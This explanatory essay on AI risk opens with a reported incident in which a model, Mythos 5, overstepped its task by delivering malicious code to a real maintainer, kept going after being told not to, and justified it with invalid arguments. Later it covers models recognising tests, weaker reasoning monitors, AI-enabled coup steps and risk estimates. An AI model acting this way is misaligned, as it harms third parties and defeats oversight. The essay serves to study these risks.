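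After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said when asked that the attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. With all 16 additions, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs, so a test that only asked questions would have missed this behavior. When the notes also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs.

The model's arguments that the maintainer was simulated were often poor. In about 90 percent of its answers, it cited as evidence a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. Every clearly invalid argument that the researchers found supported the conclusion that the target was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They suspect that training rewarded finishing tasks so strongly that it biased the model's reasoning, but they call their evidence indirect because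 they lack details of the training.

They built 100 simulated hacking challenges to find out whether other models behaved similarly, and ran each one several times. The table gives the share of runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside its task.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
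| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

The Anthropic models released after Mythos 5 did far better, possibly because Anthropic fixed the problem. Opus 5.5 had no failures in 300 runs, but by the rule of three that is still consistent with a failure rate as high as about 1 percent, and somewhat higher in practice because the runs repeat the same 100 scenarios. The newer models may also have behaved better because they recognized the test. They were much more likely to recognize that they were in an alignment test, while Mythos 5 raised the possibility in only 2 percent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot separate the two explanations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree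 about which one matters more.

### When a model recognizes the test

The main assumption behind the rule of three fails if a model can tell tests from real use, however many tests it passes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked for this ability in the internal activity of six models. A simple classifier given that activity could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones in all six, scoring above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

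*EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that recognizing a test can bias a model's results in either direction. The model might behave well because someone is watching, or badly because nothing in a simulation has consequences. The second possibility makes GPT-6 Astra's 32 percent harder to interpret. In 89 percent of its runs, the model correctly stated in its reasoning that the results it was getting were fabricated, so it might act differently on the real internet.

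A model can recognize a test without changing its behavior. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behavior, and another in which recognizing a test and acting on that recognition were separate abilities. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognize the evaluation. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which reports eight experiments on 37 open models, concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured.

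Testers can make their simulations more realistic, but AISI's incident shows the danger of making a test fully realistic. For a hacking model, that means giving it access to the real internet, where a failure can hurt someone.

### Reading the model's internals

If behavior in tests is unreliable evidence, researchers could instead study the inside of the network, an approach called *interpretability*. In principle, this could show a model's goals even when its behavior doesn't reveal them.

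For years, Anthropic's interpretability team aimed to explain neural networks completely, by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts work together. Such an explanation might have supported something close to a guarantee, but two of the leading teams no longer have it as their main goal. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced in December that Anthropic's team now concentrates on work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes as a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

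More modest methods are making progress. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains two language models together. One turns a piece of a network's internal activity into a text description, and the other tries to rebuild the activity from the text alone. If the rebuilt activity is close to the original, the description must have captured much of the information. According to the research digest *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, the method revealed that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 sometimes recognized that it was being tested without saying so.

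Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools of this kind, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard. These tools are becoming more necessary because today's monitors mostly read a model's written reasoning, and Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down.

Interpretability is better at finding problems than at ruling them out. Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who is optimistic about using it to demonstrate misalignment but adds that "failure to do so tells us little". An accurate description of a model's internal activity can still leave out the part that matters. Finding no problem would be much stronger evidence if researchers knew how often their tools miss a bad goal. They can measure this on models they deliberately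 train to have bad goals, though a goal that arises by accident might look different inside the network.

### The case for correcting errors along the way

None of this means that current models usually misbehave. In AISI's challenge, 112 of the 122 runs had no unsanctioned actions, even with the safeguards off. AISI also tested whether two Anthropic models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, would sabotage AI safety research, and neither did so spontaneously. But AISI tried only a limited number of scenarios, and it cannot rule out that the models behaved well because they recognized the test.

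Training methods are improving too. The same research digest describes work in which teaching models the reasons for good behavior across varied situations helped the lessons carry over to new ones. This is close to the remedy that worked in CoinRun. The digest also describes measuring misbehavior more accurately by replaying real conversations, which makes the tests more like ordinary use.

The best argument for optimism is that developers can release a system gradually, watch for failures and correct them, so they don't have to get everything right before release. At 10,000 uses a day, a failure rate of 0.03 percent means about three failures a day, few enough for people to study each one. Early use is also a better sample of later use than any laboratory test. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result supports this approach in theory, since an incomplete objective does less damage when people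 can keep updating it.

After its incident, for example, AISI stopped the runs, published what had happened, tightened its controls on internet access and began building monitors that watch tests as they run. The error led to better precautions, and it might have been much worse with a more capable system.

This keeps working only if people notice failures while they can still undo them. In July the deciding safeguard was a maintainer who read the code carefully, and AISI writes that the margin was sometimes narrow. Evidence from early use also goes out of date when a system gets new powers. A year of drafting emails without a serious mistake is good evidence that a model can draft emails, but it gives very little indication of what the model would do if someone put it in charge of a power grid.

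## How AI that follows instructions could still lead to a bad outcome

Even if researchers solve alignment, the outcome could still be bad, most obviously through deliberate misuse. An obedient system would help biologists design viruses as well as vaccines. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but someone who steals a model can train it to stop refusing. AI could also do great harm without anyone intending it.

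### Racing to be first

Alignment methods protect people only if developers take the time to use them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

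A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The paper looks for the *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

For example, suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, both know this, and e = 1. If the stronger team chose a safety level of 0.5, its score would be 0.3, and the weaker team could win with a safety level just under 0.2. The weaker team would rather have that small chance of success than let its rival win, so the stronger team has to lower its safety level to 0.3. Its score is then 0.5, which the weaker team can't beat even with no precautions. The stronger team wins, with a 70 percent risk of disaster.

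In general, the winner's safety level is the capability gap divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If e falls to 0.5, the safety level rises to 0.6 and the risk drops to 40 percent. Both teams would still gain from an agreement that let the stronger one finish with total safety. The stronger team's expected payoff would rise from 0.6 to 1, and the weaker team's from 0.3 to 0.5. But the weaker team could get almost 0.7 by breaking the agreement and winning with a safety level just under 0.7, so somebody would have to enforce it. In the scenario in *AI 2040*, the United States and China reach such an agreement, while one of the two endings of *AI 2027* shows a race without one.

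Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. A high μ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. With μ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

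More teams make the race more dangerous here and, surprisingly, so does more information. Knowing that it is weak, or that a rival is just behind, gives a team a reason to take risks. But when enmity and μ are both low, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own. And when teams know only their own capability and μ is high, adding teams can lower the risk, because only weak teams cut corners on safety and a weak team is unlikely to beat many rivals. Real AI developers publish benchmark scores, so they are closest to the bottom row.

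These percentages are not estimates of real risks, because the model assumes that all teams feel the same enmity, that they know exactly how dangerous their shortcuts are, and that the first AI settles the contest. It also leaves out governments and customers. Some of these assumptions make the model too pessimistic, since a company whose AI misbehaves may lose business before it wins any race. But real teams may also underestimate the danger and take fewer precautions than they would if they understood it. The more believable lesson is that close, hostile rivals have a reason to take risks that each would prefer to avoid.

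Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between AI teams and encouraging them to merge. Merging reduces the pressure to race, but it leaves fewer people in control of the technology.

### Ruling without other people's cooperation

Rulers depend on other people, who can refuse to cooperate. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow and gave up within three days, partly because elite troops refused to storm the parliament building. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces.

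Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, describe how AI could remove this limit. A small group might proceed roughly as follows:

1. A head of state, general or company executive gets AI systems that obey that person instead of the law. This could happen openly, or someone could build a secret loyalty into systems that other people later rely on.
2. The group keeps the most capable systems to itself and uses them to plan, break into computer networks and design weapons. Thousands of copies can do work that once required thousands of willing experts.
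3. AI systems replace soldiers and officials, so fewer people are in a position to refuse an order.
4. The group takes power, either by force or by gradually weakening courts and elections. It can then keep power without much help from the population.

AI systems could help with a coup while doing exactly what they are told. Davidson and colleagues recommend training them to refuse, checking them for secret loyalties, and giving more people access to powerful systems. But somebody has to decide which orders an AI should refuse, and whoever can change that list has a great deal of power. An AI that sometimes refuses orders may also be harder to correct when it is wrong.

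A coup also faces practical obstacles. Replacing an army takes years and is hard to hide, and a coup is much harder if other groups have AI that is just as good. But in the racing model, a wide lead makes the winner safer because it can take more precautions. A government that helps one developer get far ahead may therefore reduce the risk of an accident while making a seizure of power easier.

### Losing influence gradually

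Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their societies even if nobody tried to take it from them. Economies, governments and cultures now serve human interests fairly well. This is partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company, but the paper gives more weight to the fact that none of them can function without people. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has always existed.

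About 60 percent of US GDP goes to labor, and consumer spending makes up around 70 percent. Companies sell coffee because people can pay for it, and most people can pay because they work. If AI systems could do nearly all of this work better and more cheaply, companies that kept people in charge would lose business to those that did not, and most people would lose their main source of income.

Governments would also need their citizens less. If a government taxes wages and profits at the same rate, and 60 percent of income comes from wages, it gets 60 percent of that revenue from workers. If the wage share fell to 10 percent, so would the workers' share of the revenue. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with *rentier states*, which rely on income such as oil revenue and can give their citizens less attention. But Norway was a democracy before it found large amounts of oil in 1969 and has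 remained one, so strong institutions may survive such a change.

Culture has had a similar safeguard, because a belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. If AI systems produced ideas and passed them on to each other, a belief could keep spreading no matter how much it harmed people.

Kulveit and colleagues expect a loss of human influence in one area to spread to others, much as the tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape laws and public attitudes. Remedies can also backfire. A government might tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but people would then depend on a government that no longer needed them. In the milder version of this future, people are rich but have little say in what happens. In the extreme version, they compete with AI systems for land and energy and eventually cannot afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues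 add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, a co-author of the paper on coups, finds the economic argument unconvincing. He argues that people who lose their wages can still own companies and land, and that AI systems can invest for them. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners. Those owners would also have most of the money to spend on culture, so they could favor products that were good for them. If alignment works, political leaders and company executives could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and only a few dozen people might have to agree on a response.

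Davidson therefore expects a small number of people to end up with power. He guesses that all humans losing power despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He adds that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good for people, and that people would have time to respond to a gradual problem.

Defenders of the gradual account can reply that ownership is only as secure as the government that enforces it. People can also keep formal power after losing real power. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but he has little say in how the government spends them. However, English kings gave up much of their power only after a civil war and a revolution, which makes the example weaker evidence for a gradual loss. Davidson's objection does make it hard to see how the most powerful people would gradually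 lose control. But people who own no capital would still have reason to worry, because losing influence to a few rich people may be almost as bad as losing it to machines.

The gradual account also includes little about resistance. Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that it covers feedback that worsens the problem but omits feedback that would slow it. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, the Writers Guild of America used collective bargaining and a strike to demand rules on AI. Jedlička also expects the effects to differ between countries. The European Union, for instance, may absorb job losses better than the United States because it has stronger worker protections.

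This makes a smooth, worldwide decline less likely but does not make a good outcome more certain. The machine-breakers had little lasting direct effect. Jedlička thinks the worst disruption could come from conflict over AI that people expect but nobody has built yet. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI surveillance could let a government stop protests before they grow. If so, resistance would have to succeed early.

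### Disagreement about what is good

Even if AI obeys people, they still have to ask it for the right things. In *No Easy Eutopia* (Forethought, 2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask how much of the future's potential value people would achieve if they avoided obvious catastrophes and mostly got what they wanted. They measure value against a future that goes exceptionally well, at the 99.99th percentile of what could happen. A *eutopia* achieves at least 90 percent of that future's value, and a *mostly-great* future at least 50 percent.

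They count a future as half as good as eutopia if it is exactly as good as a 50–50 gamble between eutopia and near-term extinction.

One test case is a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people, with no war, little suffering and a restored natural world. Even this future could contain a serious moral mistake. If its people owned conscious AI systems as property, they might mistreat an enormous number of minds. If they let the systems vote instead, the systems could soon outnumber humans and control society, which would be a disaster on views that give special importance to human values.

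People also disagree about whether a good life consists of pleasant experience, getting what one wants, or things like knowledge and friendship that are good in themselves. This disagreement rarely matters today, because money, health and education help on all three views. But an advanced civilization could create beings that feel constant bliss and know nothing. A future full of such beings would be close to perfect on the first view and almost worthless on the third.

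MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest treating the value of the future as a product of many factors. Suppose there are ten, each with a score between 0 and 1. If all ten score 0.9, the product is about 0.35, so the future isn't mostly great. If nine score 1 and one scores 0.1, the product is only 0.1. The conclusion depends heavily on multiplying the factors, since a moral view that averaged them would rate both futures at about 0.9.

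*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects to valuing the future as a product of positive numbers, because the result can never be negative and some futures could be worse than nothing. For example, people might spread suffering wild animals to other planets. If such futures are likely enough, giving humanity more power could do more harm than good. The paper also expresses doubt that anyone can predict how today's actions would affect a world after AGI.

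MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that their conclusion is not intuitively obvious. It implies that a 60–40 gamble between eutopia and extinction is better than the certainty of many futures that seem wonderful. Many people would refuse that gamble, and they could reasonably call the common-sense utopia a good outcome. They would have more reason to worry about a serious moral mistake that most people do not notice. Past societies kept slaves and often saw nothing wrong with it. If a society made a mistake like that again, an obedient AI would help carry it out as efficiently as it would help with a good idea.

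### Institutions and resilience

In all four arguments, AI has a large and fairly direct effect on society. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, agree that AI will be transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they argue that how fast society is transformed will depend more on the speed of human and organizational change than on AI capability. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, in which Narayanan and Kapoor had developed this view, counts electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) stresses that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

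In medicine, for example, AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and colleagues want to reform institutions such as clinical trials so that people benefit sooner, while keeping the stability these institutions provide. They also call for many defenses against AI risks, of which alignment is only one, and consider *resilience* the most neglected. A resilient society can absorb harm and recover. A hospital that can work on paper for a week, for instance, will suffer less from a cyberattack.

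If they are right, several of the dangers are smaller. A developer that finishes first gains less if customers and governments take years to adopt its system, so it has less reason to cut corners. Slow economic change gives voters time to notice that they are losing influence and respond. Different institutions can also preserve different values, which makes it less likely that everyone commits to the same moral mistake.

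However, institutions slow some uses of AI more than others. A new drug needs a clinical trial, but an AI company can use a new model in its own offices the same day, and a group planning a coup would not wait for regulatory approval. Resilience helps people repair damage, but they could not undo a permanent dictatorship. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that institutions resist harmful changes partly because they need people to run them. If AI takes over that work, institutions may protect people less when they need it most.

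### Evidence that would favor each side

Part of this disagreement is about things researchers can measure. Kapoor and colleagues' view would gain support if hospitals, courts and companies were slow to let AI do what it can, especially if they stayed slow as AI improved. It would also gain support if AI kept failing at open-ended research. In the group's first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers AI agents had produced, and the group plans to repeat the tests with newer models. Its position will look weaker if reviewers start accepting such papers and companies quickly put whole research departments under AI control.

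The most informative cases for racing are those where a developer finds a safety problem while a rival is close behind. A record of developers delaying releases in such cases would show that reputation, law or conscience can outweigh the competitive pressure in the model. If developers instead shortened safety tests whenever competitors caught up, that would suggest the pressure is stronger.

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, how much money they spend without supervision, and what share of popular culture people still create. Wages are a less reliable sign because, in one simplified model in the paper, they rise during the early stages of automation and then collapse before it is complete. A decade of rising pay would therefore not refute the argument. It would be more informative to check whether people affected by industries that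 AI already runs can still change how those industries behave.

Some of the preconditions for an AI-enabled coup would be visible in advance, so people don't have to wait for one to succeed before judging the risk. The risk is higher if armed forces buy AI systems that obey a single commander, or if one company keeps a much more capable model to itself. It is lower if independent inspectors can check powerful systems for secret loyalties, and if courts and legislatures have AI as capable as the executive's.

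## Estimates of how likely a bad outcome is

Nobody can guarantee a good outcome from AGI, but that would be true even if the chance of disaster were one in a million. Estimates of the risk range from about 1 percent to over 90 percent.

### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives one of the most explicit estimates, for the period up to 2070. The estimate concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could gain from having power over people. Power helps with almost any goal, so a system with a faulty goal might try to take power and keep it.

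The argument has six premises. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, so multiplying them gives the chance that all six are.

| Premise | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
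| 4. Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces how good the future can be | 95% | 5.1% |

Premises 3 and 5 lower the overall probability most. On premise 3, Carlsmith thinks that training against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and that ordinary tests should expose many faulty systems before anyone uses them. On premise 5, he notes that a trillion dollars of damage, about as much as six Hurricane Katrinas, is very different from humanity losing control of the world, and that governments might still respond in time.

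Carlsmith calls these numbers unstable. When he tried low and high figures for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1 to 40 percent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending partly on his mood. The calculation also leaves out AI-enabled coups and other disasters in which AI follows someone's instructions.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to over 10 percent. AI progress since 2021 has made his first two premises much easier to accept. If both are certain and his other figures stay the same, the overall estimate is 9.9 percent.

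### How the list of steps shapes the answer

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump at best a 50 percent chance at each stage, which comes to about 2 percent overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave Trump 75 percent.

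*Multiple stage fallacy* uses this case to explain how a long list of steps can make almost anything look unlikely. The probability of a later step should assume that all the earlier ones have happened, but people rarely adjust their estimates enough for events they are only imagining. They also avoid extreme probabilities such as 95 percent, and they forget that events may skip a step, as when Trump won enough delegates to avoid the convention fight that was supposed to be stage six.

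Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks Carlsmith made this mistake. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares points out that someone who is "reasonably uncertain" about each of n steps will reach a total probability near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6 percent for six steps and 12.5 percent for three. His own estimates for a three-premise version of the argument were 85, 95 and 95 percent, which multiply to 77 percent. His estimates for the six-premise version multiplied to 69 percent, which he took as a sign that the longer list had lowered even his own estimate.

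Carlsmith had written the three-premise version partly to guard against this problem. To counter other effects of wording, he had also stated the argument in positive terms, as the chance that at least one premise fails. That gives 95 percent, but the calculation is the same, and Soares wanted a list of things that must go right instead.

An estimate of the risk can depend more on which steps a person chooses to list than on anything they know about AI. Suppose someone has no idea how likely any step is and gives each a 50 percent chance. They would put the risk at 12.5 percent (0.5³) if they listed three things that must all go wrong for a disaster to happen, but at 87.5 percent (1 − 0.5³) if they listed three things that must all go right for a good outcome.

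Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, argues that a good outcome requires several things to go right, and that failing at any one of them can lead to disaster. In his view, researchers must notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it. The organization that builds AGI must also be able to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and it must not leak the technology to less careful rivals.

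Carlsmith replied that some claims really are true only if many things happen. His example was being struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after winning the lottery. He also thought that nearly every story of an AI takeover includes most of his premises, so other routes to disaster are unlikely to account for most of the risk. This seems right about premises 4 and 5, since an AI system can hardly take over the world without doing great damage.

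Soares is more persuasive when he argues that the probability of each step depends on the earlier ones. A world in which AI has already caused a trillion dollars of damage probably manages AI badly, so the chance of something worse may be well above 40 percent. Carlsmith was sympathetic to this argument and had been thinking about revising premise 5.

However, links between steps also make Soares's list less discouraging. Suppose humanity is equally likely to be competent, clearing each of three hurdles 90 percent of the time, or incompetent, clearing each one 10 percent of the time. The chance of clearing any one hurdle is then 50 percent, but the chance of clearing all three is about 36 percent, rather than the 12.5 percent it would be if the hurdles were independent. Soares accepts that humanity's chance of survival is higher than the product of the separate chances, but he remains pessimistic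 because he thinks the world has shown little competence so far, for example in its response to COVID-19.

### What surveys and panels have found

Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and published the results in 2025 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 5 or 10 percent, depending on how the question was worded. The respondents know a lot about AI, but few of them study forecasting or catastrophes.

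The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tried to get more careful answers with its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to Hadshar's summary, written with the institute, 169 people took part between June and October. Roughly half were *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts, and the rest were specialists in AI or other risks. They worked through four stages of forecasting and discussion, with incentives to be accurate and to persuade each other.

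The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) now runs a regular panel of 339 experts, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). FRI last asked them about catastrophe in May and June 2026, and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (FRI, 2026) gives the results. The experts answered for a slow future, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

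The table shows median estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the world's population within five years.

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI specialists, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

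The two groups of experts are different people, so the table does not show that experts have become less worried. The median expert thinks AI would account for about two-thirds of the risk of a catastrophe this large this century if progress is rapid, and about 30 percent if it is slow.

The figures are far higher for smaller disasters. The same panel gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. A separate study by MIT FutureTech and the MIT AI Risk Initiative consulted 272 experts from 37 countries in late 2025. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026), the experts judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe within five years. A loss of over $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe, so this result is less alarming than it sounds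 beside FRI's figures. Headlines that report "the risk of AI catastrophe" without defining it can therefore be badly misleading.

The panel also expects rapid progress to bring large benefits. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports forecasts that include a 10-year rise in life expectancy. Someone could, without contradiction, expect AI to improve most people's lives and still see a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe that kills hundreds of millions.

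### Why debate did not bring the groups together

After months of debate, the AI specialists in the tournament still put the risk from AI by 2100 nearly six times as high as the superforecasters did. Later, in May 2023, superforecasters reviewed Carlsmith's argument and gave their own probability for each premise, which helps explain where such groups disagree.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
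|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems are feasible | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Safe versions much harder to build | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith that people would build dangerous systems and that making them safe would be hard, but much less worried about what would happen next. The 2026 panel fits this pattern, since its superforecasters gave the smaller kind of AI disaster a 70 percent chance, slightly more than the experts did.

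The dispute is largely about whether people would contain the damage, and both sides cite past disasters. Soares points out that COVID-19 cost trillions of dollars and that governments still have not stopped risky research on viruses. Carlsmith points to Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, two much smaller disasters that provoked a strong public reaction against nuclear power. In 2026 some of FRI's forecasters again expected early disasters to lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. Nobody can tell from these cases how governments would react to a rogue AI system.

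The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the two groups on 38 questions with known answers by mid-2025 and found them about equally accurate overall. Their track records therefore gave neither group much reason to defer to the other.

The specialists may also have chosen their subject because it worried them. Carlsmith says this of himself and of the people he talks to most. In the tournament, the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters about risks in general. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median specialist gave a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 9 percent. But superforecasters earned their reputation on questions about the next few months or years, and nobody knows how well their skill at these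 carries over to forecasts for the rest of the century.

Carlsmith changed his own estimate only a little after reading the superforecasters' reviews. Their written arguments did not persuade him much, and he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was.

### From near-certain disaster to low risk

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the most pessimistic well-known position. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die. The claim is conditional on someone building it, which they want governments to prevent. In 2022 Soares put the overall chance of ruin within our lifetimes at over 90 percent.

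Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gives lower odds but over a much shorter period. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down, and said the risk of takeover would then be significantly more than 10 percent. The median expert on FRI's panel gave a 1 percent chance of catastrophe by the end of 2030, even if progress is rapid. A takeover need not kill a tenth of humanity, and the panel answered five months before METR's November results, but the gap is still large.

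Christiano was speaking as a private citizen. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, quotes him as wanting AI companies to stop working on better algorithms "right now". He wants them to secure their models and research first, because otherwise someone could steal a dangerous system while its developer was trying to slow down. He also thinks no single current approach has more than a 50% chance of keeping superintelligence under control.

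Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, sums up Christiano's view as a 50 percent chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can. If a takeover requires superintelligence, this estimate must cover more than the next year, because Christiano gives only a one in three chance of superintelligence by then. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz himself considers losing control in 2027 possible but unlikely, and says nobody has shown him a plan that would make superintelligence built that year likely to go well.

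Similarly, the case for low risk relies on there being many routes to safety. Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that AI systems will mostly do what their developers train them to do. Developers may also be able to correct mistakes as they release systems in stages, and they will have longer to do so if organizations adopt AI slowly, as Kapoor and colleagues argue. If any one of these protections is enough to prevent a disaster, a disaster can happen only if all of them fail.

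The weakest part of the case is an analogy some people use to argue that even a powerful AI with strange goals might leave humans alone. Humans keep bees because bees are useful, avoid jellyfish because fighting them is not worth the trouble, and ignore plankton. But humans have also wiped out many rainforest species without any hostility, just because they wanted the land. Greater ability would make it easier for an AI to avoid people but also easier to get rid of them, and the analogy gives no reason to think the AI would avoid them.

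The behavior of current models is better evidence, though people disagree about how much it shows. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and the researcher Ege Erdil disagreed about how well much more powerful AI systems would treat people and how relevant it is that today's systems mostly seem nice. Good behavior in ordinary use is some reassurance, but a model may behave well only while people can still stop it, and a race between developers could weaken several of the protections at once.

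### Near-certainty needs proof too

A bad outcome is not guaranteed either. To show that disaster is certain, someone would have to rule out every way events could end well, including those where alignment turns out to be easier than expected or governments stop the race. Soares does not claim to have done this, and he allows that people might become much more competent about AGI and that his whole way of thinking about the problem might be wrong.

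titotal, a commenter on his post, objected that the post also relies on an unlisted premise, that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. Rob Bensinger replied that human brains did not evolve to do science, so machines could become far better at it. He cited AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed 2,500 years of human knowledge of the board game Go after about 72 hours of playing against itself. He called this a strong hint, not a proof. Go has exact rules that a computer can simulate perfectly, whereas taking over the world would mean dealing with armies, factories and billions of people. Christiano thinks a system trained entirely inside a data center could take over anyway. That is a serious possibility, but a claim of over 90 percent requires it to be nearly certain.

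Confident optimists also have to justify their estimates. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* pointed out that putting the risk by 2070 at 5 percent means being about 95 percent sure that no such disaster will happen, which is "an awful lot of confidence". Someone who puts it at 0.1 percent has to be almost sure that at least one of the protections will hold, though nobody has tested any of them against a superintelligence.

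### Why nobody can calibrate these numbers

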